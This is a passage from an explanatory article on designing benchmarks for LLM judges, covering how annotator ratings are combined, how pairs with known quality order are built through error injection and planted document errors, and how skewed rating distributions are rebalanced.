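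- **Self-preference.** The team examined twelve pairings of a judge with a response model from its own family. In nine of them the judge favoured the related model, by 5.2 to 11.0 points. But GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10.0 points and disfavoured GPT-4's by 7.0, so belonging to the same family does not fully explain the effect.

Comparing judges with humans is a strength of this design. A judge that often picks longer responses is not necessarily biased, since longer responses may often be better, and the human labels give an idea of how often they are.

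### From several ratings to one label

A single annotator is a risky basis for a gold label. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, the decision to allow or block a text based on one rating differed from the whole rater population's decision for 30 percent of items. Using three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other factor they varied. The exact figures depend on how they simulated the raters, but it is unsurprising that more ratings help.

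Several ratings need a rule for combining them. The rules can give quite different labels, as some invented ratings from three annotators show:

| Ratings | Mean | Majority | Unanimous only | Full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 3 | 3 | all on 3 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 3.00 | none | dropped | a third each on 2, 3 and 4 |
| 3, 3, 4 | 3.33 | 3 | dropped | two thirds on 3, a third on 4 |
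| 1, 5, 5 | 3.67 | 5 | dropped | a third on 1, two thirds on 5 |

#### Averaging

Ratings are usually averaged, but Hu and colleagues give two arguments against this. First, outputs with the same mean rating may differ in quality. Ratings of (2, 3, 4) and (3, 3, 3) have the same mean, but the steps on a rating scale are in order and not necessarily the same size, so the 4 may not exactly cancel the 2. Second, the mean hides that annotators disagreed in the first case but not in the second.

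The other argument is that averaging creates quality levels that may not exist. Three ratings from 1 to 5 can produce 13 different means, only five of which are ratings an annotator could have given. Hu and colleagues tested whether the extra levels correspond to real differences by having people compare pairs of SummEval summaries. In the first group of pairs, all three original annotators had given one summary the same rating. Two of them had also given the other summary that rating, and the third had rated it one point higher or lower, so the means differed by a third of a point. In the second group, both summaries had unanimous ratings, one point apart.

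The new judgments matched the order of the averages in 42 percent of pairs in the first group and 88 percent in the second. The sample had only 50 pairs from each group and only two annotators, whose results Hu and colleagues averaged. With so few pairs, 42 percent is not clearly different from guessing, but the gap between the two groups is too large to be an accident of sampling.

It is less clear how much this counts against averaging. The first group was bound to be harder because its ratings differed by a third of a point, compared with a full point in the second. The second group also contained only unanimous ratings, which are the clearest cases. The re-test did not compare (2, 3, 4) with (3, 3, 3), so the argument about equal means still rests on general reasoning about rating scales. The experiment shows that a benchmark should not penalise a judge for getting the order wrong when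 two summaries differ by a single point from one annotator. Means may still be useful for larger differences, or for ranking systems over many articles, where much of the individual noise averages out.

Averaging human ratings can also make a judge look better than it is. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) notes that a judge scored against the mean of three people's ratings can seem to match humans better than humans match one another, only because the humans were scored against single ratings, which are noisier.

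#### Majority vote

A majority vote gives a label that some annotator chose, and it discards one careless rating out of three if the other two agree. It gives no label when all three differ, and it records a 2–1 split the same way as a unanimous vote.

The result also depends on who is on the panel. Zhang, Meng and colleagues turned SummEval's ratings into pairwise preferences and tried to predict each annotator's labels from the other annotators' labels. Crowd workers outnumber experts five to three in this data. The majority vote predicted the crowd workers' labels 64.7 percent of the time and the experts' labels 44.8 percent of the time.

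Their own method weights the annotators instead of counting them equally. It estimates each annotator's typical errors and, for every pair, the probabilities that A wins, B wins or the two tie. Without any LLM verdicts, it matched 68.9 percent of crowd labels and 43.7 percent of expert labels. With verdicts from GPT-4o-mini added, it matched 42.3 percent of crowd labels and 65.3 percent of expert labels. The designer cannot tell from these statistics which group is right, and so has to decide whose judgment the benchmark should represent. Adding an LLM's verdicts to gold labels for testing LLM judges is also questionable, because judges that resemble the added model would probably score better.

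#### Keeping only unanimous items

Hu and colleagues also tried keeping only the SummEval summaries on which all three experts agreed. This removed the doubtful labels but left only 200 of the 1,600 summaries for coherence and 228 for relevance. For some aspects, nearly all the remaining ratings were 5.

Unanimous ratings can still be too coarse. Three people may all give two summaries a 3, even though they would have given one a 5 and the other a 6 on a ten-point scale. If a judge correctly scores the second summary slightly higher, the difference counts as an error when its scores are correlated with the gold ratings.

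#### Keeping the full distribution

The last option is to keep all the ratings and use their distribution as the label. A researcher can then run the judge several times on each item and compare the distribution of its verdicts with that of the human ratings. However, three annotators give only a crude estimate of how a larger population would rate the item.

Even a full distribution of labels can mislead if annotators could choose only one answer. Guerdan and colleagues show this with a dataset of online comments rated for toxicity, in which the published labels combine "not toxic" and "hard to say". Some annotators in that combined group might also have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable answer. If none would have accepted it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions to allow or block comments matched the human ones 61 percent of the time, and Mistral Small's matched 6 percent of the time. If 30 percent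 would have, the figures were 55 percent for Sonnet and 84 percent for Mistral Small. Sonnet scores higher against the majority vote in both cases, and the published labels don't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

### When annotators really do disagree

All these rules need reconsidering if the annotators' disagreement is more than error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement caused by lost concentration or unclear guidelines, where the designer should fix the mistake or the task, from disagreement that is worth recording because the question depends on the annotators' own beliefs and experience.

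Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured how common the second situation is in two datasets of chatbot responses, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where at least three people had assessed each pair. Annotators disagreed about the better response in 39 percent of MultiPref's pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2's, not counting cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference.

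The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and noted likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length was a factor in 38 percent of the MultiPref sample and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample. In one pair, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one response has 356 words while the other has 53. Formatting and ambiguous prompts were also common factors. Errors in the responses were a factor in only 14 percent of the MultiPref sample and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample.

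The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from personal preferences rather than annotator mistakes. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they inferred the causes from the texts. Even when two texts differ in length, for example, the annotators can disagree because one of them was careless. Asking the same annotators again after a few weeks would be a better test, since a real preference should mostly stay the same.

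If they are even roughly right, a benchmark that keeps only items people agree on is easier than real use, because people agree most readily when one text is plainly better. It is also narrower, because it loses many of the pairs that contrast a short answer with a long one, or a cautious answer with a compliant one, where a judge's own biases have the most influence.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend using only high-agreement items when a judge scores chatbots. In MultiPref, an LLM judge named a winner in 73.8 percent of the pairs of responses on which people disagreed, about as often as in the pairs on which they agreed (73.1 percent). The researchers also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a chatbot test scored by an LLM. Whenever the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, the compliant response scored higher. A chatbot that asked the user to clarify an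 ambiguous request lost in five cases out of six. Such a test penalizes developers for reasonable policies on when a chatbot should refuse or ask for clarification.

That is a good reason to remove divided items from a test of chatbots, but it is also a reason to keep them in a test of judges. A judge that habitually names a winner where people are split has a fault, and a benchmark without divided items cannot detect it. The designer can keep these items in a separate group and give credit for a tie, or for a spread of verdicts close to the human one. Publishing each annotator's ratings along with the combined label is also worthwhile, because anyone who prefers another rule for combining them can then apply it without paying for new annotations.

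## Making texts whose quality order is known in advance

Test set designers can avoid some of the cost and disagreement of human labeling by producing texts whose quality order is known in advance. One method pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. Another pairs a plain answer that follows the instruction with an attractive one that doesn't. A third takes a good text and adds errors to it. None of these methods needs an annotator to pick the better text, but each can produce a wrong gold label, for example when the "incorrect" answer is actually correct or the added error does no harm.

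### Pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one

*JudgeBench* starts from hard questions that come with an answer and a program for checking responses. Its designers took college-level exam questions from MMLU-Pro, reasoning and mathematics problems from LiveBench, and programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They then followed four steps:

1. Sample several responses to each question from one strong model, GPT-4o.
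2. Mark each response as right or wrong.
3. Drop every question on which all the responses are right or all are wrong.
4. Pair a right response with a wrong one to the same question.

The third step makes the pairs hard, because a model that gets a question right only some of the time will probably also have trouble telling its right responses from its wrong ones. It also removes most of the questions. Of 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, 100 from each of 14 disciplines, only 347 produced both right and wrong responses. The designers drew 11 pairs from each discipline, which gave 154 pairs on general knowledge. Another 98 pairs test reasoning, 56 mathematics and 42 programming, for a total of 350. The set is small, but the ranking of six judges stayed the same when the designers enlarged the knowledge part to 770 pairs.

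Automatic marking could mark correct answers wrong. For the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o had to write its chosen letter five times in a row, and a program searched for the repeated letter. One response chose the correct option, I, but ended in "IIIIi", so the program marked it wrong. Judges given a pair built on that response would have had to choose between two correct answers. The designers therefore had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, also mark the MMLU-Pro and LiveBench responses, and removed those on which the model and the program disagreed. On MMLU-Pro the two agreed 97.7 percent of the time. The other 2.3 percent could have had a disproportionate effect on the set, because a question that GPT-4o always answers correctly can enter it only through a marking error.

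Both responses in each pair come from GPT-4o. Taking the right response from one model and the wrong one from another would have been simpler, but the wrong response would then often come from the weaker model, and a judge could find it by the quality of the writing. Models also have recognisable styles, and a judge may favour its own. Using one model mostly removes these differences. The right responses average 562 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the wrong ones 561, so a judge gains almost nothing by preferring long answers.

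The drawback is that the set is especially hard for the model that wrote it. To measure this, the designers built a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses. As a judge, Sonnet scored 64.3 percent on GPT-4o's pairs and 44.8 percent on its own. GPT-4o scored 56.6 percent on its own pairs and 53.9 percent on Sonnet's, so Sonnet did better on the first set and GPT-4o on the second. A score below 50 percent is not necessarily worse than guessing, because judges saw each pair in both orders and had to be right overall. Flipping a coin each time would achieve that for a quarter of the pairs. A designer who wants to compare GPT-4o with Sonnet should use pairs written by neither model.

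"Hard" also means hard for a particular model at a particular time. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, already reached 80.9 percent on the GPT-4o pairs. The pipeline stays useful because anyone can rerun it with a newer model and newer questions.

A good score on the set mostly shows that a judge can work out the answers, which is a narrower skill than judging. GPT-4o solved 54.6 percent of the questions when asked to answer them itself, close to its score of 56.6 percent as a judge. The two scores differ more within subjects. In programming, GPT-4o solved 73.8 percent of the problems but judged only 59.5 percent of the pairs correctly, while in mathematics judging was easier than solving. For multiple-choice questions, the gold label depends only on the final letter, so a response labeled correct may have reached it through bad reasoning or a lucky guess.

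### Traps for judges that reward polish

*JudgeBench* tries to keep style out of the comparison, but LLMBar, introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023), uses style to mislead the judge. It has 419 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other departs from it. The researchers took 100 "natural" pairs from existing preference data, discarding or editing those without a clear winner. In the other 319, they gave the worse response the better style.

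The largest group of traps, 134 pairs, uses neighbouring instructions. For each instruction, a program searches the same dataset for the most similar one below a set similarity limit. A weak model answers the original instruction, and a stronger model or a person answers the neighbour. For example, the original instruction might ask which three French rivers flow into the Atlantic, and the neighbour might ask which three are best for a boating holiday. The weak model correctly names three rivers, while the other answer is lively and well organised but answers the wrong question.

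For 92 more pairs, GPT-4 wrote the neighbouring instruction and ChatGPT answered it. The researchers wrote 46 pairs by hand. They also asked GPT-4 for responses that look good but are unhelpful or wrong, but most of the results were either correct or obviously wrong, and they kept only 47 pairs. GPT-4 is an old model, but the difficulty of writing a convincing mistake on request also appears in newer benchmarks.

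Zeng and colleagues then filtered the candidate traps. Four judges based on ChatGPT compared the texts in each pair in both orders, and the team dropped the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They then checked and edited the remaining pairs by hand. Team members who had not built the set judged a sample of 80 pairs, with two people judging each pair, and agreed 94 percent of the time.

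With a simple prompt, GPT-4 was right on 93.5 percent of the natural pairs and 73.1 percent of the traps. A reward model trained on human preferences was right on only 38.0 percent of the traps, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Scoring below chance, rather than near it, shows that the model tends to favor surface qualities over substance when the two conflict. ChatGPT also fell below chance in some set-ups, but the filter had removed traps that ChatGPT handled well, so its score can't fairly be compared with the others.

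A trap set measures how well a judge does when the worse answer is the more polished one, but not how often that happens in use. It also favors a judge that is biased against well-written answers. It makes sense to report results on natural pairs and traps separately, as Zeng and colleagues do.

### Adding one error at a time

A pair of texts has only two levels of quality, but Hu and colleagues needed long series of summaries, each slightly worse than the last, for the unrated part of their benchmark. They made these series by injecting errors in three stages.

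The first stage splits each aspect into sub-aspects, so that the injected errors vary. A model told fifteen times to make a summary "less coherent" might well repeat the same trick. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 proposed candidates, and the researchers selected and refined them by hand:

| Aspect | Sub-aspects | An error could be (invented examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | logical flow, thematic consistency, clear references, connections between sentences | a "she" with no earlier mention of a woman |
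| Consistency | factual accuracy, logical consistency, no added opinion, correct names and dates | the wrong month |
| Fluency | grammar, word choice, spelling and punctuation, no redundancy | "the council have vote" |
| Relevance | coverage of important points, no unimportant points, staying on topic, necessary context | the colour of the mayor's tie |

The second stage produced the good summaries that the series start from. GPT-4o wrote each one in three or four sentences, with instructions to include all the important information and nothing else. The researchers sampled repeatedly and used a simple selection procedure to keep the most varied summaries. The stage took about 10,000 calls and cost $6.

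One reason to start from model-written summaries is that human-written references are often less consistent with the source article. Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, use the BBC dataset XL-Sum, in which an earlier manual review had found that 37 percent of the English summaries contained information a reader could not infer from the article. In their own check, GPT-3.5-Turbo split each summary into separate facts and looked for each one in the article. It found support for 69 percent of the facts in the human summaries and 85 to 90 percent of those in the summaries made by models and other programs. The checker was unreliable, since it rejected between 6 and 14 percent of facts when comparing them with the summary they came from. The gap between human and machine summaries is still larger than that error rate.

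The third stage adds the errors. In each round, o1 receives the article, the current summary and one randomly chosen sub-aspect. It must add one error that differs from the existing ones and leave those unchanged. The new error must clearly violate the assigned sub-aspect and stay within it. o1 then returns the changed summary, which is the input for the next round, and states where the new error is.

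Fifteen rounds give 16 summaries, including the starting one. With 100 articles and four aspects, that makes 6,400, which took 6,000 calls to o1 and cost $90. The replies in Topical-Chat are shorter, so Hu and colleagues stopped after seven errors, which gave 2,400 replies. For the rated part of their benchmark, they had o1 add several errors at once and then needed a separate procedure to turn the results into ratings.

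### One summary through three injections

Take the invented article about the swimming pool again, with a few more facts. Inspectors found cracks in the roof. The council then voted 7 to 2 to close the pool until March. Until it reopens, residents can swim in the next town, Milford, at the usual price. The aspect is consistency, and the starting summary is correct:

*After inspectors found cracks in the roof, the council voted 7 to 2 to close the swimming pool until March. Until then, residents can swim in Milford at the usual price.*

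| Round | Sub-aspect | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct names and dates | "March" becomes "May" |
| 2 | logical consistency | "After inspectors" becomes "Before inspectors" |
| 3 | no added opinion | "a poor substitute" follows "at the usual price" |

The final version reads:

*Before inspectors found cracks in the roof, the council voted 7 to 2 to close the swimming pool until May. Until then, residents can swim in Milford at the usual price, a poor substitute.*

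Each version agrees less well with the article than the one before, so the order is right, but the three steps lower the quality by different amounts. The first step could keep someone away from an open pool for two months. It also makes the second sentence false, because "until then" now means May, so one injection produces two errors. The second step removes the reason for the closure, which makes the summary less informative as well as less accurate. The third adds a stray opinion that few readers would mind.

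The sub-aspect in round 3 covers speculation as well as opinion, so o1 could instead have written "until May, though the date may change". The article doesn't say this, so it counts as a third error under the rules. But it could also keep the reader from relying on the date, which is wrong. A sensible judge could therefore prefer this version to the one with two errors, and the benchmark would count that as a mistake.

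### Does every added error make a text worse?

Hu and colleagues assume that cumulative errors "objectively ensure" a gradual decline in quality. The case for this is stronger than it may look, because each summary contains all the errors of the one before. The order is right as long as each new error does some harm, given the errors already there, even if a terrible error is followed by a trivial one.

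Severity matters when someone compares summaries from different series. A summary with one wrong reopening date can be worse than one with three misplaced commas. The number of errors therefore gives an order within a series but is not a quality score.

Even within a series, the quality order can be wrong for several reasons. A new error may make an earlier one less serious, as in the pool example. o1 may ignore the prompt and overwrite an earlier error, or correct a mistake in the starting summary. The change may also fail to worsen the intended aspect. If that aspect is relevance and o1 deletes an unimportant detail, the summary has arguably improved. Or the change may damage a different aspect, and a judge that reacts to general sloppiness then gets credit for assessing the intended one.

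A short text can also become too crowded with errors. Fifteen errors in a summary of three or four sentences is about four or five per sentence, and the text may then be so bad that one more makes no difference to any reader. Some sub-aspects also require opposite changes, since one kind of relevance error removes important points and another adds unimportant ones.

There is little human evidence on all this. Two annotators checked 100 items from the rated part of the SummEval rebuild and compared neighbouring summaries in 100 items from the series. Their judgments matched the benchmark's labels 84.5 percent of the time overall, which Hu and colleagues call satisfactory. They don't report the two halves separately, so if the halves counted equally, the match on neighbouring summaries could have been anywhere from 69 to 100 percent. Some of the mismatches may also be the annotators' own errors.

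The judges' results are hard to interpret for the same reason. GPT-4o ordered neighbouring summaries correctly 66.9 percent of the time, averaged over the four aspects. It did better when the summaries were further apart, and better near the start of a series than near the end. Judges may find it harder to spot one more error in a bad text, or the late labels may be less reliable because the late errors do less harm. Separate human comparisons of early and late neighbours would help to distinguish these explanations. Until someone collects them, the most trustworthy comparisons are those in the first few steps of each series and those between summaries several errors apart.

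The early steps are also closer to real use. Current models rarely write four grammatical errors in a sentence, and a judge's ability to rank such sentences is weak evidence of how it would rank two fluent summaries, one of which omits the main point. A designer could give the later steps less weight or make shorter series, but would still need to compare the texts with real outputs to learn whether a single injected error resembles the mistakes models make by themselves.

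### Conversations with the same temptation

Neighbouring texts in an error series are almost identical. This is harmless if the judge scores each text alone, but a judge that sees two side by side can find the one difference and check whether it is an error, without assessing either text as a whole. *RankJudge* (May 2026) raises this objection to plain error injection and proposes a different design for user-assistant conversations.

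Each item has two separately written conversations based on the same reference document (a machine-learning paper, a biomedical text or a company's annual report). One conversation has a single flaw in a single turn, so the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw are all known in advance. A judge gets credit only if it identifies all three, which makes success by guessing much less likely.

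Separate writing alone would open another shortcut. Suppose the flaw is a made-up answer to a question that the document can't answer. If only the worse conversation contains such a question, a judge can find the flaw by looking for unanswerable questions. So the user in the better conversation asks one too, and the assistant there admits that the document doesn't settle it. The other six types follow the same principle:

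| Flaw | Worse conversation | Better conversation | Pairs generated | Pairs verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | a later turn conflicts with an earlier correct claim | claims stay consistent | 132 | 96 |
| Evasion | the answer circles around the central point | direct answer with exact figures | 165 | 126 |
| Disorganisation | a muddled structure buries the answer | the main point comes first | 174 | 34 |
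| Made-up answer | a confident answer without support | admits the limits of the document | 180 | 156 |
| Forgotten instruction | a later turn breaks an early request | keeps to the request | 147 | 86 |
| No clarification | guesses what an ambiguous question means | asks the user | 231 | 178 |
| Unnecessary refusal | claims the document has no answer when it does | answers | 171 | 145 |

The designers started with a list of flaws from earlier research. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro samples from existing conversation benchmarks, asked it for flaws the list didn't cover, and reviewed its proposals themselves. They left out overlapping types of flaw, since a judge can't name the right type if two fit equally well.

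The generating model, GPT-5.5, plans each conversation in a pair before writing it. In the plan, it specifies what the user asks in every turn and which part of the document the assistant needs. Users follow one of seven patterns, such as sceptical, misinformed or vague, to vary the conversations. For the worse conversation, the model also specifies which turn contains the flaw and roughly how the flaw should appear. The flawed turn must match the others in tone and length, and the assistant must not announce that it is about to leave the topic.

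GPT-5.5 is then used again to run three checks. The first is for contradictions within the plans, and 1,194 of 1,200 pairs passed. The second is whether the conversations follow the plans, with the flaw in the declared turn and nowhere else. Of the remaining pairs, 1,031 passed, or 86 percent. In the third, GPT-5.5 splits the assistant's turns into separate factual claims and looks for each one in the document, which must support every claim outside the flawed turn. That left 821 pairs, 80 percent of those that reached this check and 68 percent of the original 1,200. Biomedicine lost the most pairs at this stage, 101 of 344, compared with 38 of 342 in machine learning.

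Automatic checks are defensible because checking a pair is easier than judging it. The checker is told which flaw should be where. However, this may also make it too likely to report that flaw. GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations as well as checking them, so if it misreads a passage while writing, it may misread it in the same way while checking. Using a checker from another developer would be an easy improvement. The designers later had people examine a sample, and removed some suspect items.

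Some flaws are also much harder to inject than others. All the pairs with made-up answers or unnecessary refusals passed the second check, but 130 of the 174 pairs with disorganised answers failed it. Disorganisation is harder to inject because it is a matter of degree, while a refusal is either present or not. If the model shuffles an answer only slightly, the answer remains clear and the check rejects it. If the model shuffles too much, it tends to drop or distort a fact, which creates a different flaw.

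One pair that did pass shows how narrow the range is. A user wrongly believes that a paper's main contribution was a new training algorithm. Both assistants give the same three corrections, but one starts with that misunderstanding, while the other starts with a minor detail about training settings and reaches the main correction only halfway through the paragraph. Many readers might not mind the difference. Flaws like this are common in real chatbot answers but make up only 4 percent of the verified pairs. An injection pipeline tends to produce flaws that are easy to define, regardless of how common those flaws are in real use.

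*RankJudge* favours the model that generated its texts, whereas *JudgeBench* puts that model at a disadvantage. GPT-5.5 ranked second of 21 judges on the published *RankJudge* set, which it had generated. When the designers generated a smaller set with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third, while the order of the other 19 judges hardly changed. One guess is that a model recognises the flaws in *RankJudge* because it added them on purpose, according to its own idea of what such flaws look like. It may have more trouble with the wrong responses in *JudgeBench* because they contain mistakes it made without noticing. Whatever the cause, designers can leave the generating model out of the ranking, or generate the set with two models and compare the results.

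### Planting the error in the source document

Judges often check answers that a model wrote from retrieved documents, such as search results or a company's manuals. Selvam and Ghosh's Eval-Pair Matrix, from July 2026, produces wrong answers of this kind without prompting any model to write a bad one. A model answers from passages in which one fact has been changed, and it may repeat the false fact. The judge is given only the question, the answer and the original documents.

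In the record about attendance at US women's basketball games, a language model changed the 48 percent rise to 35 percent in three passages, and GPT-5.4 then repeated the false figure in its answer. Apart from that number, the answer is what GPT-5.4 would normally write.

The hard part is changing the documents cleanly. The model that makes the change has to pick a claim on which the answer depends, choose a type of change from a fixed list (a different name, number, date, cause and so on), and rewrite every passage that states or implies the claim. Half the records needed changes in no more than two passages, but one needed 14. A record then has to pass five checks:

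- the new value is of the same type as the old one and fits the grammar;
- a faithful answer to the question would change;
- all the rewritten passages support the new claim;
- nothing in them gives away the old value;
- the original passages contradict the new claim.

In one of the 25 records that failed, the question was about the benefits and risks of an Ethereum upgrade for long-term investors, and the altered fact was how many of 19 earlier upgrades had moved the price. An answer could omit that number, and changing it would then introduce no error.

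Selvam and Ghosh tested whether judges are lenient toward their own model's answers. Three models answered each question, and the same three judged every answer, so the judges could be compared on the same answer. Comparing a judge's results on its own answers with its results on other models' answers would not be fair, because the answers differ in how hard they are to judge. Grok, for instance, refused or called the evidence insufficient 74 times and GPT-5.4 only 16 times. Judges caught planted errors in their own model's answers 0.5 percentage points less often than the other two judges did, with a margin of error from 2.7 points less to 1.7 points more. Any leniency is therefore small, at least for these three models and for factual errors.

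The design loses some of the certainty that makes injection attractive. Only 437 of the 897 answers stated the changed fact alone. Many others were refusals, missed the point or never mentioned the fact, so GPT-5.4 was used again to label which answers had adopted the planted error. Because these labels come from a model and not from the construction, they may be wrong.

An answer without the planted error can also contain a different one. In one case, the question was how recent changes at the US Securities and Exchange Commission had affected the reporting of leases. The answer did not contain the planted claim, but it attributed another body's accounting rule to the Commission. The judge correctly flagged this error, but the automatic label counted it as a false alarm. A person reviewed 25 such apparent false alarms and found none that were clearly the judge's fault. Of these, 22 were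 real errors of this kind, two were mistakes in the label and one was unclear.

The label covers only the planted error, but the judge has to look for any error, so an answer labeled correct may still contain a mistake. Error series and paired conversations have the same weakness when the "clean" text has a flaw that nobody planted, but their checks or nested order limit the effect on the labels. When errors are planted in documents, a designer has two options. The judge's prompt can ask only about the one claim, which makes the labels fit but gives the judge a strong hint. Or someone can check the answers that avoided the planted error for other mistakes before the benchmark counts them as correct.

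## Assigning ratings and balancing the set

An error series ranks texts but doesn't show how good any of them is. Testing a judge that gives ratings from 1 to 5 requires enough texts of known rating at every level. Hu and colleagues built the rated part of their benchmark because the human ratings they started from were spread far too unevenly across the levels.

### Too many fives

The SummEval summaries on which all three experts agreed have these ratings:

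| Rating | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 14 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 29 | 14 | 10 | 19 |
| 3 | 33 | 5 | 24 | 37 |
| 4 | 14 | 1 | 2 | 84 |
| 5 | 111 | 1,306 | 1,150 | 83 |
| Total | 200 | 1,340 | 1,191 | 228 |
| Correct if a judge always answers 5 | 55.5% | 97.5% | 96.6% | 36.4% |

A judge that always answers 5 is right about fluency 96.6 percent of the time, but its linear weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is zero. No statistic can make up for a lack of texts at a particular rating. Only one summary has a unanimous 4 for consistency, which is too few to measure how well a judge recognises a 4. The coherence ratings are better spread but cover far fewer summaries.

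The same skew can make a real model look better than it is. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. On SummEval, Mistral-v3 passed for consistency with a score of 0.87, while other models scored around 0.45. Human annotators had given consistency a 5 in 89 percent of cases. Mistral gave a similar share of fives, while the other models gave a 5 about 30 percent of the time. Yet Mistral's ratings on SummEval had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human ones. Matching how often the annotators gave a 5 has some value, but Mistral would be of little help to a user who needs to find the inconsistent summaries.

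A set's skew depends partly on who rated it. *Rating Roulette* (2025) compares the ratings that experts, crowd workers and several models gave SummEval's summaries. The crowd workers' ratings had nearly the same distribution for all four aspects. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3 agreed with the experts much better than the crowd workers did, but their ratings were still distributed very differently from the experts'. So although only two summaries got a unanimous four for fluency, a stricter panel might have found hundreds of that quality.

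Researchers still use these ratings as they are. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), for instance, tests judges on 700 SummEval summaries and uses the mean of the three expert ratings as the gold label.

### Repairing a skewed set afterwards

A designer whose labels are already skewed can discard texts from the large classes, duplicate texts from the small ones, or weight the texts unequally. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, call a balanced set ideal but say designers rarely get one, because they don't know the labels when they collect the texts and because rare faults such as safety violations are expensive to find. Discarding texts wastes the money spent on labelling them, and duplicating texts distorts the set.

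On SummEval, discarding is hopeless. Equal numbers at every rating would leave ten summaries for fluency and five for consistency.

Weighting can balance the set while keeping all the texts. *The Alternative Annotator Test* suggests inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to items with rarer labels. For fluency, the two summaries rated 4 would each count as much as 575 summaries rated 5, and together they would make up a fifth of a judge's score. A judge that got one of them wrong would lose ten points.

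Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, which is the judge's accuracy on each class, averaged with equal weight. Their example has two judges that look for safety violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contain one:

| | Violations found | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 of 83 | 133 of 917 | 85% | 81% |
| Judge B | 47 of 83 | 69 of 917 | 90% | 75% |

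Plain accuracy favours judge B, which misses 36 violations, while judge A misses 20. Collot and colleagues prefer A because they want to compare chatbots by how often they violate a policy. If two chatbots truly differ by 10 points, A will report a difference of about 6.1 points on average and B one of 4.9. (The factor is the share of violations found minus the share of harmless responses flagged.)

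Judge A's advantage is reduced by its additional false alarms, which make its measured rates noisier. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that both judges would need about the same number of responses to detect a given difference between chatbots with violation rates near 8 percent. Still, in a simulation of 100,000 choices between three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked chatbots best 75.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.5 percent for plain accuracy. The simulated judges had randomly drawn error rates, though, and many were much worse than anyone would use.

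Under balanced accuracy, a judge can't raise its score by always giving the most common answer. But accuracy on a class with two texts can still be only 0, 50 or 100 percent, so a finer measurement requires more texts in that class.

### Rating new texts against old ones

Hu and colleagues made the missing texts and rated them automatically, in four steps:

1. **Make candidates.** In a single call, o1 adds several errors that don't overlap to a good summary by GPT-4o. Different numbers of errors give candidates of different quality.
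2. **Choose anchors.** For each aspect and rating, five summaries from the original SummEval serve as examples of that rating.
3. **Compare.** GPT-4o mini compares a candidate with the anchors, one at a time.
4. **Assign a rating.** A formula picks the rating whose anchors the candidate resembles most.

They ran a small part of the data first to learn roughly how many errors lead to each rating. They could then aim for the ratings they needed with fewer comparisons.

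#### Choosing the anchors

A good anchor for rating 4 is a summary that both the experts and GPT-4o consider a 4. For each summary, Hu and colleagues took the three expert ratings and ten GPT-4o ratings and added up three distances: how far the expert ratings are from 4 on average, how far GPT-4o's are, and how far apart the two means are. The summaries with the lowest totals became anchors.

Suppose the experts gave one summary 4, 4 and 4, but GPT-4o gave it a 3 all ten times. Its total is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The experts gave another summary 4, 4 and 5, and GPT-4o gave it eight 4s and two 5s. Its total is 0.33 + 0.20 + 0.13, or about 0.67. This lower total makes it the better anchor, even though the experts disagreed about it.

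Such cases must have occurred. Only one summary received a unanimous 4 for consistency, so the experts disagreed on at least four of the five consistency anchors for that rating. They also disagreed on at least three of the five for fluency. This probably does little harm, because when Hu and colleagues had people compare summaries again, a one-point difference in one expert's rating meant very little.

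#### The formula

For any rating *r*, let W(*r*) be the share of that rating's anchors that the candidate beats, and L(*r*) the share it loses to. Ties count as neither. In this notation, which is simpler than the published one, the score of a rating is:

score(*r*) = W(*r* − 1) + L(*r* + 1) − |W(*r*) − L(*r*)|

The candidate gets the rating with the highest score. A text that deserves a 3 should beat the anchors rated 2 and lose to the anchors rated 4, so W(2) and L(4) should both be close to 1. It should win about as often as it loses against the anchors rated 3, and the last term subtracts any imbalance, so a perfect fit scores 2.

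Here are invented results for one candidate:

| Anchors | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rated 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Rated 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Rated 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Rated 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

- Rating 2 scores 1.0 + 0.4 − 0.8 = 0.6.
- Rating 3 scores 0.8 + 0.8 − 0 = 1.6.
- Rating 4 scores 0.4 + 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.8.

The candidate is rated 3. Ratings 1 and 5 can't be checked with the formula as printed, because it requires anchors rated 0 and 6 respectively, but neither is plausible for this candidate. Hu and colleagues print the same formula in the preprint and the published paper, and don't explain in either how to handle ratings 1 and 5.

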